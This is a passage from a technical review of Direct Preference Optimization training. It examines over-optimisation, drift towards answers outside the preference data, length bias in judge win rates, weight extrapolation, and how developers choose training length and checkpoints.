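The 92,000 pairs constrain only 92,000 gaps between answers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10²³⁵ possible summaries of 50 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, infinitely many models reach the same minimum loss while giving probability to unseen answers. The proof lets the probability of each answer vary independently, but a real network uses the same weights for every answer, so the probabilities of similar answers tend to move together. The proof therefore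 shows that the loss permits this kind of drift, but not that training will produce it.

To see whether training does, they built a miniature version of the problem in which a small recurrent network made three choices in a row, with three options each time, giving 27 possible paths. They trained it on three example paths and then on a single preference between two of them. With all three losses, a substantial share of the probability moved to paths outside the preference data. With IPO and SLiC, the probability of the two paths in the data could fall a long way. The results were similar for β values from 0.01 to 0.5, but DPO's results varied considerably between repetitions.

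A single preference is an extreme case, but Geng and colleagues produced a comparable effect in a real language model. Before training, Llama 3.2 3B averaged 5.9 bold headings per answer on their test prompts. After DPO on about 16,000 pairs in which the preferred answer had three headings and the rejected one had two, it averaged 81, and in one published example it put almost every word in bold. When both answers in each pair had three headings, the average barely changed. The model learned from the unequal pairs that more headings were better, and none of those pairs penalised it for writing more than three.

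Rafailov and colleagues also suggest why a small β makes matters worse. In their account, a DPO model in effect estimates at each token how much reward the rest of the answer can bring. The estimate covers every possible next token, including those that never occur there in the data, and a smaller β gives more weight to the highest-valued one. Suppose eleven tokens are equally good, but training has accidentally overrated one unseen token among them by 1 point. That token gets 21% of the weight when β is 1 and more than 99.9% when β is 0.1.

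None of this links the Reddit summarisers' falling win rates to particular unseen answers. Song and colleagues' HyPO experiment is closer to a direct test, because penalising drift on newly generated answers raised the win rate.

Quality can also peak without any unseen answers. Geng and colleagues studied a simple two-class classifier that learns to prefer one teacher's labels to those of a weaker teacher. They proved that, with enough input dimensions, the classifier usually improves if training stops in time, even if it is already better than both teachers.

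Suppose the student is right 80% of the time and the teachers 70% and 60%, and that the errors of all three are unrelated. Under the update rule, the student's accuracy peaks at about 80.2%, returns to 80% after about twice the training needed to reach the peak, and falls towards 57% with unlimited training. The useful difference between the teachers outweighs their errors at first, but the errors accumulate and replace what the student had already learned.

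The gain in this example is tiny. The simplified loss has no reference model and never levels off, so it exaggerates the long decline. Still, the example suggests that preventing drift to unseen answers would not remove every peak.

### How developers now choose the length of training

Developers of early DPO recipes paid little attention to any of this. The Allen Institute for AI made three passes over the preference data when training its first Olmo model, with a β of 0.1, according to *OLMo* (2024). The peak learning rate was the same as in Rafailov and colleagues' runs. For the model's successor, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the second highest of five learning rates worked best, so results were worse when the rate was too high as well as when it was too low.

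Geng and colleagues tuned the amount of training data along with other settings. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT for one epoch to prefer answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to those from a 1.5-billion-parameter one, using either the full dataset of 264,806 pairs or subsets of 100,000, 150,000 and 200,000. Training on a subset was typically slightly better than training on the full dataset. The best run, chosen from several settings and five random seeds, raised the average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4.

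The comparison of data sizes alone is weak evidence for a peak. Geng and colleagues give no scores for the separate sizes, and three of the four options were subsets, so a subset would have come first about three times in four even if all four had been equally good. The result does show that the last 65,000 pairs added little.

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, make a stronger claim: in models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, they found that performance peaks at a point that depends on the task, and that further preference training then harms it. They therefore tune dataset size alongside the learning rate, and describe early stopping as important. They compare the resulting models on a suite of benchmarks and try each one by hand. Geng and Ivison also worked on Olmo 3, so its results are not a fully independent check on their own findings.

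The final settings for three of the models show how much the right amount of training can vary. The Think models write out their reasoning before answering, while the Instruct model answers directly.

| | 7B Think | 32B Think | 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | 150,000 | 200,000 | 260,000 |
| Epochs | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Steps, at 128 pairs each | about 1,170 | about 1,560 | about 2,030 |
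| Peak learning rate | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 7 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Steps × peak learning rate, relative to 7B Think | 1 | 1.2 | 22 |

The last row is a crude measure of how much training each model received. It differs by a factor of about 22 between two models of the same size, so a rule such as "stop after a quarter of an epoch" could not cover both. The number of pairs is also weaker evidence about early stopping than it seems. Ettinger and colleagues list 200,000 prompts for the Think models and about 260,000 for Instruct, so two of the three runs used everything on the list. But the researchers may have cut the lists to the size that worked best.

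All three runs used a β of 5. The Olmo 3 loss divides each answer's log-ratio by the answer's length, so for a 50-token answer this β restrains the model only as tightly as the older value of 0.1 does in ordinary DPO. For a 500-token answer the equivalent value is 0.01, and for the long reasoning of a Think model it is smaller still. Published values of β are comparable only if the losses treat length in the same way.

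Tuning the dataset size also differs from saving checkpoints during one long run and keeping the best. The learning rate in the Olmo 3 runs falls steadily to zero over the run. Leaving aside the warm-up, a checkpoint halfway through a long run has received 1.5 times as much total learning rate as a finished run on half the data, and it has not had the small final updates. Even if the halfway checkpoint is worse than the final one, a shorter run might have been better than both. Testing this properly requires several training runs, which takes more compute.

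Even then, one stopping point has to serve every task. Preference training raised the 7B Instruct model's LC win rate on AlpacaEval from 21.8% to 43.3% and its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 65.1 to 79.6, but its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 20.0 to 18.8. The 32B Instruct model's LC win rate rose from 42.2% to 69.7%, while its safety score fell from 92.1 to 88.9. These before-and-after scores cannot show whether programming or safety peaked earlier in the run, but tasks peaking at different times would produce this pattern. A judge's preference for long answers cannot explain lower scores on most of the benchmarks, because a program can check their answers.

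## The case that an early plateau hides unfinished learning

A win rate can also flatten early while the model still has plenty to learn. Judges tend to favour longer answers, and a model can learn to write longer ones within the first hundred or so steps of preference training. The win rate then jumps, and later improvements look small by comparison.

Suppose a model starts level with its opponent and improves at a constant rate, adding 0.1 to its log-odds of winning in every tenth of an epoch. Its answers also get much longer in the first tenth, and the judge's preference for longer answers adds a one-time 1.0. The win rate rises from 50% to 75% in the first tenth, then slowly to 88% by the end of the epoch. The first tenth therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the gain in win rate but only a tenth of the real improvement. With 256 test prompts, the next step, from 75% to 77%, is smaller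 than the standard error, so a developer could see a plateau and stop there, leaving the model undertrained and its answers long.

### A jump in length

In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) argue that something like this explains why DPO often seems to finish early. They trained Pythia 2.8B for two epochs, with a β of 0.1, on dialogues where annotators had compared answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. At intermediate checkpoints, the model answered the same 256 held-out prompts, and GPT-4 compared each answer with the one the annotators had preferred.

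Within the first 10% of an epoch, the model's answers became almost twice as long as the SFT model's, and its win rate peaked. Over the rest of the two epochs, length and KL kept growing but the win rate did not improve. The dataset has about 160,000 pairs, so a tenth of an epoch is roughly 125 steps, and the learning rate did not finish warming up until step 150.

The training data favored longer answers only slightly, yet the model's answers became much longer. Preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, a gap of about a twentieth of a standard deviation. But as with the bold headings in Geng and colleagues' experiment, training on the pairs pushed the model toward more, and nothing in the pairs indicated how much was enough.

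Park and colleagues then changed the loss. They started from the usual objective and subtracted a charge of λ for every token in the answer (they write α for λ). The derivation of DPO then goes through as before, except that the reward is now the ordinary implicit reward plus λ|y|, where |y| is the number of tokens in answer y. The loss becomes

> −log σ( β · log[π(A)/ρ(A)] − β · log[π(B)/ρ(B)] + λ|A| − λ|B| )

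with A the preferred answer and B the rejected one. When A is longer, the extra term makes the pair look partly learned already, so training pushes less on it. When A is shorter, training pushes harder. Suppose the two answers differ by 50 tokens and λ is 0.01. At the start of training, the push on the pair is proportional to 0.38 if the preferred answer is the longer one and 0.62 if it is the shorter one. Ordinary DPO would give 0.5 in both cases.

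With this loss, answers hardly lengthened during training, and the win rate rose steadily through both epochs. The final checkpoint had a higher win rate than the ordinary run's, with less than 40% of the KL and answers little more than half as long. If GPT-4 favours long answers, that bias put this model at a disadvantage, which makes its higher win rate more convincing.

The result still rests on one pair of runs with one small model. With 256 prompts, the 90% error bars on a win rate near 50% are about 5 points either way. The paper also gives λ as 0.1 for the regularised run, which is probably a mistake, since its other experiments on the same dialogues use 0.005 and 0.01. At 0.1, a 50-token gap would make the two pushes 0.007 and 0.993, so training would begin by almost ignoring pairs in which the preferred answer was much longer. The paper also names two different versions of GPT-4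 as the judge, and they may differ in how much they favour longer answers.

The ordinary run does not quite match the worked example either. Steady improvement hidden by a one-off jump should still raise the win rate by the end, but this win rate stayed flat for nearly two epochs. The answers were also getting longer, which should have raised the win rate further because the judge favours length. Either extra length no longer improved the judge's ratings, or it was offsetting a decline in other aspects of the answers. The second possibility is over-optimisation, hidden by the judge's bias.

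Park and colleagues hypothesise that in the ordinary run the model learned to favour length and failed to learn the more complex preferences, which it had time to learn in the regularised run. If they are right, the early checkpoint was about as good as the ordinary run would get, but more could still be learned from the data.

The test may still have missed some learning. Part of the dataset rewards harmless answers, but the judge was instructed to decide only which response was more helpful. A model that got better at declining dangerous requests would not have scored higher for it and might have scored lower.

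### How much of the implicit reward is length?

Park and colleagues regressed the implicit reward on answer length to find out why the answers grew longer. They found little or no relationship for answers in the dataset, but length explained between 30% and 46% of the variance for answers that the trained models wrote. They conclude that DPO learns a reward that works well on familiar answers but gives too much weight to length on unfamiliar ones, much as a separate reward model can.

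Part of that figure comes from how implicit reward is calculated, though. The log-ratio of a model's own answers is positive on average and is summed over tokens, so longer answers tend to have a higher implicit reward even if the model has learned nothing more than British spelling.

A rough calculation suggests that the effect is large. Suppose a model's answers average 150 tokens, with a standard deviation of 75, and differ from the reference by an average of 0.03 nats per token. For small changes, the variance of a log-ratio is about twice its mean, so an answer of average length has an expected log-ratio of 4.5 nats, with a variance of about 9. An answer one standard deviation longer has a log-ratio 2.25 nats higher on average. Length then explains 2.25² / (2.25² + 9), or about 36%, of the variance in log-ratios, even if the model has no learned bias toward longer or shorter answers.

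The same arithmetic has the opposite effect on the dataset's answers. If the reference model learned to write such answers during SFT, their average log-ratio is negative and should become more negative with length. A real preference for longer answers could cancel that downward slope and leave the relationship flat. The regressions are therefore weak evidence about the model's preferences. The doubling of answer length is better evidence that DPO exaggerated the data's slight preference for longer answers.

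Rafailov and colleagues ran similar regressions on their Reddit summarisers, with a separate fit for each model size and checkpoint. Length explained much more of the implicit reward for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the two larger ones, and it also explained more when the KL budget was tight. They suggest that a model relies more on simple features such as length when its capacity is limited, either because it is small or because the KL budget keeps it close to the reference model.

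Their result for model size could come from the same arithmetic, because the smallest models drifted furthest and more drift per token raises the share that length explains. The result for KL budgets is harder to dismiss. A smaller budget allows less drift, so length should explain less, but they found that it explained more. That fits the idea that a model learns length first and other features later, when it has moved further from the reference, though it doesn't show that the later changes are improvements.

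### The hump survives length regularisation

If length alone caused the early peak, controlling length during training should remove it. Rafailov and colleagues tried this with Pythia 2.8B on the Reddit summaries, using Park and colleagues' loss. Park and Rafailov worked on both papers, so they were partly testing their own earlier explanation.

The regularised models did better when the comparison controlled for length. But at low KL they had lower win rates than ordinary DPO models, and their win rates still rose and then fell as KL grew. Rafailov and colleagues say that regularisation may even have made over-optimisation worse.

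The length explanation predicts the shortfall at low KL. Writing more is an easy way to win the judge's preference early on, and a model that can't do it has to win by other means. Length seems to account for some of the early rise in these runs but little of the later decline, which needs another cause, such as the drift towards unseen answers.

This is hard to reconcile with Park and colleagues' steadily improving run, unless that run stopped too early to show a decline. It ended with less than 40% of the ordinary run's KL, which is less than 63% of the distance on the square-root scale. The tasks also differ. Park and colleagues' own regularised models did slightly worse than ordinary ones on Reddit summaries and slightly better on dialogue, but neither difference was statistically significant.

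### A run that was still improving

Some DPO runs show no early peak. In *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) worked with Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with one epoch of DPO on about 61,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4. They trained shorter versions from the same SFT model, using 10%, 20% and 40% of the full 478 steps, and tested them all on AlpacaEval. The shares of the final gain are calculated from the published win rates.

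| Share of the full training data | Raw win rate | Share of final raw gain | LC win rate | Share of final LC gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 4.7% | 0% | 8.7% | 0% |
| 10% | 5.9% | 12% | 10.4% | 20% |
| 20% | 8.6% | 39% | 12.9% | 49% |
| 40% | 12.1% | 74% | 14.6% | 69% |
| 100% | 14.7% | 100% | 17.3% | 100% |

A developer who stopped at 20% of the data would have missed about half the LC gain and more than half the raw gain. The last 60% of the data added about 2.7 points on both measures. This gain is modest given that a raw win rate near 15% over 805 prompts has a standard error of just over 1 point, but there is no sign of a decline.

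Longer answers did inflate the raw win rate between 20% and 40% of the data. Over that stretch, the average answer grew from 294 to 407 tokens on a separate set of prompts. The raw win rate rose by 3.5 points, while the LC rate rose by only 1.7.

As with the Olmo 3 dataset sizes, these are separate runs, so the table probably overstates how much a single long run has left to gain at the 20% mark. Under the common cosine schedule, the learning rate falls slowly at first and reaches zero at the end. Ignoring warm-up, a checkpoint 20% of the way through the full run would therefore have received nearly twice as much total learning rate as the finished short run.

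AlpacaEval's strong opponent also makes the early gains look small. On the log-odds scale that Bradley–Terry uses, the model trained on 20% of the data had made 52% of the final raw gain and 56% of the final LC gain, which still left nearly half the progress to come.

Rafailov and colleagues' summarisers peaked at around step 180. Zheng and colleagues used the same batch size and peak learning rate, and their run on 40% of the data lasted 191 steps, yet training on all of it still gave better results. The models and data were different, but the optimiser may also explain some of the difference. Park's and Rafailov's experiments used RMSProp, and Zephyr's recipe uses AdamW. When Zheng and colleagues trained on 20% of the data with each optimiser, RMSProp gave longer answers (344 tokens against 294) and a higher reward-model score (4.88 against 4.37). RMSProp seems to take a model further in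 the same number of steps, so the peak would come after fewer steps or epochs.

### Pushing an early model further

If a short run has moved the model in the right direction but not far enough, it might be possible to move it the rest of the way without more training. ExPO, a method from Zheng and colleagues, subtracts the SFT model's weights from the trained model's weights, multiplies the difference by a number greater than 1, and adds the result back to the SFT weights. Multiplying by 1 would just return the trained model, while multiplying by 2 moves every weight twice as far from its SFT value as training did.

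They chose the multiple by trying several values and scoring the answers to 1,000 development prompts with a reward model. The lengths below are averages on those prompts, and the win rates come from AlpacaEval.

| Share of the full training data | Best multiple | Raw win rate | LC win rate | Answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 5.9% → 17.9% | 10.4% → 16.3% | 262 → 541 |
| 20% | 3.5 | 8.6% → 22.7% | 12.9% → 21.3% | 294 → 567 |
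| 40% | 1.5 | 12.1% → 17.7% | 14.6% → 16.6% | 407 → 594 |
| 100% | 1.3 | 14.7% → 18.0% | 17.3% → 20.2% | not reported |

The model trained on a fifth of the data went from 12.9% to 21.3% LC, well above the 17.3% that full training reached. This is the best evidence in the experiment that the early model was undertrained. It also suggests that early training teaches a model more than length, since most of the gain remained after the correction for length.

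But the extrapolated answers were also 1.5 to 2 times as long as before, and the raw win rate gained more than the LC rate in every row. For comparison, the preferred answers in the training data averaged 319 tokens. When Zheng and colleagues raised the multiple beyond its best value, scores dropped sharply and answers grew abnormally long, with some models writing gibberish or failing to stop. The usable range can be very narrow. For the 40% model, a multiple of 1.5 was best and 1.6 was already worse than no extrapolation.

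Zheng and colleagues think that longer training yields a worse direction to extrapolate because the model gradually picks up spurious features such as length. This would explain why the 20% model overtakes the 40% model after extrapolation, but not why the fully trained model also does better than the 40% one.

To test the idea, they sorted the training pairs by the length of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, from longest to shortest. They then trained on the first 10%, 20% or 40% of the sorted list and compared the results, before any extrapolation, with runs on randomly chosen pairs. The scores come from the reward model.

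| Share of the full training data | Random pairs: score | Random pairs: length | Sorted pairs: score | Sorted pairs: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.59 | 262 | 4.62 | 770 |
| 20% | 4.37 | 294 | 5.05 | 748 |
| 40% | 5.30 | 407 | 4.90 | 671 |

Here an early jump in length produces an early lead and then a peak in one model, and the model that started slowly overtakes it. A developer comparing the two at 10% or 20% would have chosen the wrong one. Extrapolation barely helped the sorted models at 10% and 20%, and not at all at 40%. The experiment was designed to exaggerate the problem, and the sorted runs used different pairs as well as a different order, but it shows that a length shortcut can produce the pattern that Park and colleagues describe.

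How far the weights move also matters, independently of how much data the model sees. Training on 20% of the data at four times the usual learning rate gave a reward-model score of 5.33, about the same as training on 40% at the usual rate. Repeating the 20% subset for a second epoch raised the score from 4.37 to 4.93, but a third epoch lowered it to 4.47. The same small dataset could therefore leave a model undertrained after one epoch and past its peak score after three.

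Zheng and colleagues also applied the method to twelve released models, with 1.8 to 70 billion parameters, that had already completed preference training. All twelve improved, by 0.3 to 4.5 points of LC win rate, which Zheng and colleagues take as a sign that released models are often undertrained. An overtrained model should get worse when pushed further from its starting point, and one they tried, Storm-7B, which had been through three rounds of DPO, collapsed at a multiple of only 1.1.

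However, the judge does not measure everything that matters. InternLM2 20B gained 10.1 points of raw win rate but only 2.4 points of length-controlled (LC) win rate, so much of its apparent improvement came with longer answers. Extrapolation also tended to amplify the side effects of preference training, so a model can be undertrained for a chat benchmark when it is already overtrained for arithmetic. In the Zephyr experiments, DPO had lowered scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and extrapolation lowered them further.

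### When low KL means too little training

Low KL may suggest that a model has not been over-optimised, and in Song and colleagues' experiment, the models that stayed closer to the reference had higher win rates. But KL is also low when training has barely changed the model.

Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) found both cases in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*. They trained Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium with many combinations of settings and scored its answers with a separate reward model. They compared DPO with SimPO, which uses no reference model, and LN-DPO, which divides each answer's log-ratio by its length.

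Among the best runs of each method, lower KL accompanied better results. DPO's best run had a KL of 55 from the SFT model, while LN-DPO's had a KL of about 41, 16% shorter answers and a slightly higher win rate against the SFT model. But when Ahrabian and colleagues widened the comparison to the top tenth of settings, DPO had the lower KL because many of its runs had failed to learn beyond the SFT model, so ranking those runs from lowest KL to highest would have put the failed ones first.

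Park and colleagues found something similar when they compared values of β. Ordinary DPO with a β of 0.5 stayed close to the reference model and produced fairly short answers. Length-regularised models with a smaller β produced answers of about the same length but drifted further from the reference, and their win rates were nearly 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries. Longer answers can't explain the gain that came with the extra drift, so the runs with a β of 0.5 had learned less than the data allowed.

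A checkpoint can have a weak win rate and a low KL even when training has moved its weights in a good direction. Zheng and colleagues trained a model on 20% of the data with AdaGrad, which made slow progress in this setting. The model's reward score was 3.42, lower than the AdamW model had reached with half as much data. When they multiplied the AdaGrad model's weight change by 16, the score rose to 6.25, higher than with any other optimiser, learning rate or number of epochs they tried on that data, though the average answer also grew from 246 to 603 tokens.

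## The case for choosing checkpoints by judge scores

Proxy reward, KL and DPO's training statistics are poor guides to a checkpoint's quality. Judge win rate is flawed too, mainly because it is biased toward long answers. The case for using it is that it measures roughly the right thing and that the alternatives select worse checkpoints in practice.

### Why a form of win rate

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, ask which ways of scoring a model follow from preference data alone. Such a score depends on the prompts, the preferences of whoever compares the answers, and a fixed opponent, which they call the anchor. They require the score to meet two conditions.

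One condition covers the simplest case, in which there is a single prompt, the model always gives answer y, and the anchor always gives answer y₀. The score must then be an increasing function h of the probability that people prefer y to y₀. Without this condition, a model could score well by giving only answers that people dislike.

The other condition is that a mixture's score must be the weighted average of its parts' scores. For example, if a model behaves like model 1 in 30% of cases and like model 2 in the rest, its score must be 30% of model 1's score plus 70% of model 2's. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and of anchors. Each answer then counts in proportion to how often the model gives it.

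Only one formula satisfies both conditions. Any model is a mixture of models that always give the same answer, and prompts and anchors break down in the same way, so the score has to be an average over the simplest cases:

> score = average of h( probability that people prefer y to y₀ )

The average runs over the prompts, the model's answers and the anchor's answers. If h leaves the probability unchanged, the score is the raw win rate.

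Reward accuracy does not fit the formula, because it is measured on pairs of responses from a dataset, which the model might almost never write. Average reward fits if Bradley–Terry holds, with h as the log-odds. Proxy reward is therefore a reasonable kind of measurement, but the reward model can be wrong about what people prefer, and so can a judge. The theorem is about true preferences, so it supports a judge's win rate only as far as the judge's preferences match them.

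It also doesn't specify h, and the choice of h can change which of two checkpoints scores higher. Suppose there are two equally common prompts. People prefer checkpoint A's answer to the anchor's 60% of the time on both prompts. They prefer checkpoint B's answer to the anchor's 95% of the time on one prompt and 20% on the other. A has the higher raw win rate, 60% against 57.5%, but B has the higher average log-odds, 0.78 against 0.41.

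The mixture condition is stronger than it looks, because under it a model that gives a dangerous answer once in a thousand prompts loses at most a tenth of a percentage point of raw win rate, and a model gets no credit for varied answers. Anyone who cares about rare dangerous answers or variety has to measure them separately.

Strictly speaking, the length-controlled win rate fails the theorem's conditions, because two answers with the same chance of beating the anchor can receive different scores if one is longer. One could defend the correction by arguing that the judge's verdicts misrepresent what people want and that the correction removes this distortion. That may well be right, but it is a claim about the judge that can't be proved or disproved from the theorem.

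The choice of anchor also matters a good deal. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tried 22 models as the anchor on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. They compared each resulting ranking with one based on human votes, using Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. With DeepSeek-v3 as judge, τ ranged from 0.32 to 0.58 depending on the anchor.

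The choice of anchor mattered about as much as the choice of judge, and the strongest and weakest models made the worst anchors. OpenAI's o3, the strongest of the 22, beat every other model on about 500 of the prompts, so its results on those prompts couldn't be used to compare the others. This is a problem for checkpoint curves, because the usual anchors are the SFT model, which a successful run soon outperforms, and a much stronger commercial model.

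### Why a lower loss can go with worse answers

Zhang and Ranganath give two reasons why a lower DPO loss need not bring a higher win rate. First, the loss does not measure the model's drift towards answers outside the dataset. Second, the loss is not a function of how often people prefer the model's answers, and this would be true even if the pairs always came from the model's current answers.

For example, suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 70% of the time, the model starts out giving each half the time, and β is 1. The loss falls from 0.69 to its minimum of 0.61 when the model gives A 70% of the time. If training continues until the model gives A 95% of the time, the loss rises to 0.93, but the win rate against the starting model also rises, from 54% at the minimum loss to 59%. The loss rises because it penalises the model for giving A more often than people prefer it, while the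 win rate keeps rising as the model gives A more often.

The problem is with DPO's loss, not training losses in general. Zhang and Ranganath also trained Pythia 2.8B by reinforcement learning on several forms of win rate, in 72 settings across two datasets. In those runs, the training loss predicted the test win rate better than the choice of h or β or the quality of the preference estimates did. For DPO, they recommend choosing checkpoints by something other than the loss.

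In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) observed the mismatch in real runs. They trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters with DPO for several epochs on UltraFeedback, a widely used set of preference pairs. After every epoch, Llama 3 70B compared the model's answers to the AlpacaEval prompts with those of the starting model. Win rate rose over the first few epochs and then dropped sharply. The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss (the loss on held-out pairs) was not the one with the best win rate, and higher losses tended to go with better win rates, as in the example.

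Some researchers still choose checkpoints using held-out pairs. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025), for instance, describes keeping the checkpoint that has raised the preferred answer relative to the rejected one on the largest share of validation pairs.

### A test on many runs

Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, ran the largest test of these rules so far. They trained five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and three Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion, on the preference data released with Olmo 3. Each run made one pass through about 259,000 pairs in 2,031 steps.

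The researchers trained every model on a grid of nine settings, which combined learning rates of 1, 2 and 4 × 10⁻⁶ with β values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. They extended the grid to between 10 and 18 settings per size for the Qwen3 models. They saved a checkpoint every 200 steps, or about every 10% of training, and scored each one on eleven benchmarks.

Four of the eleven benchmarks were chat benchmarks, on which a judge compares answers: Arena-Hard, MT-Bench, length-controlled AlpacaEval and an Elo rating (a Bradley–Terry score) against a pool of other models. The other seven were static benchmarks with fixed scoring rules, covering science, mathematics, common sense, truthfulness and following instructions. Two judges, Qwen3-Next 80B and Gemma 4 31B, scored the chat answers separately, and the main results use Qwen's scores.

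The choice of settings mattered a lot. At 4 billion parameters, the best run was 295 Elo points above the worst, which means it would win about 84% of direct comparisons. DPO gained 176 points over the SFT model, but the worst runs ended below it.

Mahadik and colleagues judged each selection rule by its regret and its rank correlation. Regret is how far the chosen run falls short of the best one, as a share of the gap between best and worst, so it is 0 for the best run and 1 for the worst. Rank correlation (here Spearman's ρ) compares two complete orderings, and is 1 if they match, −1 if one reverses the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Four invented runs show how the two measures differ.

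| Run | Final win rate | Rank by final win rate | Rank by validation loss | Rank by early win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 57% | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 52% | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| D | 40% | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Validation loss picks run C, which is 8 points below the best run on a 20-point scale, so the regret is 0.4. Early win rate picks B, for a regret of 0.15. For four runs, ρ is 1 minus one-tenth of the sum of the squared rank differences, which gives 0 for validation loss and 0.8 for early win rate. Regret and ρ can disagree. A rule that ranked the runs A, D, C, B would have a ρ of only 0.2 but no regret, because it picks the best run.

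In the Qwen3 runs, choosing the run with the lowest validation loss gave an average regret of 0.62 on the chat benchmarks, 0.50 on the static ones and 0.53 on all eleven. If scores were spread evenly between worst and best, picking a run at random would give about 0.5. For the 0.6B model, the run with the lowest loss had the worst chat score. Pooled over the five model sizes, the rank correlation between loss and results was 0.18 for chat and 0.10 for static.

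Validation loss also did about as badly as chance on the static benchmarks, which no judge scores. Without that result, the case against validation loss could be circular, because if judges reward the wrong things, a rule that disagrees with them might be the better one.

Part of the problem is that β changes the scale of the loss, so losses from runs with different values are hard to compare. But comparing only runs with the same β did not make the rule reliable. Its correlation with the overall score ranged from −0.67 at 0.6B to 0.67 at 14B. Reward accuracy on the training data was more misleading, because a developer who had tested it only on small models would have thought it excellent. Measured the same way, its correlations were 0.95 and 1.00 at the two smallest sizes, but −0.23, −0.40 and 0.11 at the others.

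Validation loss did better in an earlier set of runs by the same group, where a search algorithm tried 20 settings per model over a much wider range of β, aiming for the lowest loss. Choosing the run with the lowest loss would have given an average regret of 0.16 on the static benchmarks and 0.39 on chat. However, a wide search includes more bad settings, which stretches the scale and makes any sensible choice look better, and the SFT models were also different. Still, the loss had a rank correlation of 0.67 with static scores, so it is not always useless, though its correlation with chat scores was only 0.16.

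### How much the judges agree

The table gives rank correlations for the Qwen3 models. The two middle columns are averages over pairs of benchmarks, and the judges' column compares their combined chat rankings of the nine shared settings.

| Model size (parameters) | Between chat benchmarks | Between static benchmarks | Between the two judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.47 | 0.03 | −0.27 |
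| 1.7 billion | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| 4 billion | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| 8 billion | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| 14 billion | 0.63 | −0.10 | 0.95 |

The chat benchmarks usually ranked checkpoints similarly, whereas rankings on static benchmarks depended on which test was used. This is partly to be expected, because school mathematics and physical common sense are different skills, while all four chat benchmarks use the same judge to assess roughly the same thing. Agreement between two separate judges is therefore stronger evidence. That agreement was lower on single benchmarks than on their average, falling to 0.45 for MT-Bench at 14B, so averaging several benchmarks seems to help.

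The failure at 0.6B looks more like a lack of agreement between the rankings than real opposition. With nine runs, two unrelated rankings typically have a correlation of about 0.35, positive or negative, by chance. Mahadik and colleagues suggest that the smallest model's answers may have been too similar for the judges to tell apart, and they warn against using very small models to choose settings for larger ones.

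AlpacaEval's results for Llama 3.1 8B were another exception. The other three chat benchmarks ranked the runs almost identically, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.95, but their correlations with AlpacaEval were between −0.17 and −0.42. Mahadik and colleagues suspect the cause is AlpacaEval's format, in which the judge gives a one-token verdict with no reasoning. Answer length is another possible cause. Only AlpacaEval corrected for length, so the other three may have agreed partly because they all reward longer answers.

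Two judges that both favor long answers can agree with each other and both be wrong. This is the main limit on what agreement can show. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) compared judges with people directly. Five judge models re-judged 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous answers. The comparisons covered nine systems, and the human votes gave a clear winner for 23 pairs of systems.

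Two inexpensive judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, picked the same winner as human voters in 22 of the 23 pairs. Their verdicts were also less noisy than human votes. In those 22 pairs, 25 verdicts were enough to identify the winner reliably, while eight of the 23 pairs needed 50 or more human votes.

GPT-6 Luna, however, reached a clear conclusion on only 14 pairs and was right on seven of them. Kendall's τ with the human ranking ranged from 0.17 for Luna to 0.89 for the two best judges, and the larger Claude models, at 0.67, did worse than Haiku. The two best judges each got only one pair wrong, but it was the same pair, so their agreement added no information. Without human votes, a developer would not have known whether their judge was accurate.

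Han and Kim found that three of the five judges favoured systems from their own provider. This bias should mostly cancel when comparing checkpoints of one model, but a bias towards length will not cancel if response length changes during training. Judges can also become less reliable once training optimises for their scores, though these runs did not do that.

### From choosing a run to stopping one

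Judge scores can also reduce the training needed. After 600 steps, or about 30% of a run, the ranking of runs on all eleven benchmarks already correlated with the final ranking at 0.85, 0.90, 0.85, 0.76 and 0.63, from the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest. For the 4B model, picking the top-ranked run at that point would have identified the eventual winner, whereas copying the best shared setting from the 1.7B model would have produced almost the worst run available.

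The chat scores alone behaved similarly when Mahadik and colleagues repeated the shared grid on UltraFeedback. At about 30% of training, their correlations with the final chat ranking were between 0.65 and 0.85. Earlier correlations could be erratic. For the 1.7B model, the correlation rose from 0.08 at step 96 to 0.72 at step 144.

These results don't show where a single run should stop. The runs could rank the same at step 600 as at the end whether they had all peaked by then or were all still improving. Mahadik and colleagues use early scores to drop weak candidates and do not offer a stopping rule. They also trained each setting with only one random seed, so some of the differences between neighbouring settings may be due to chance.

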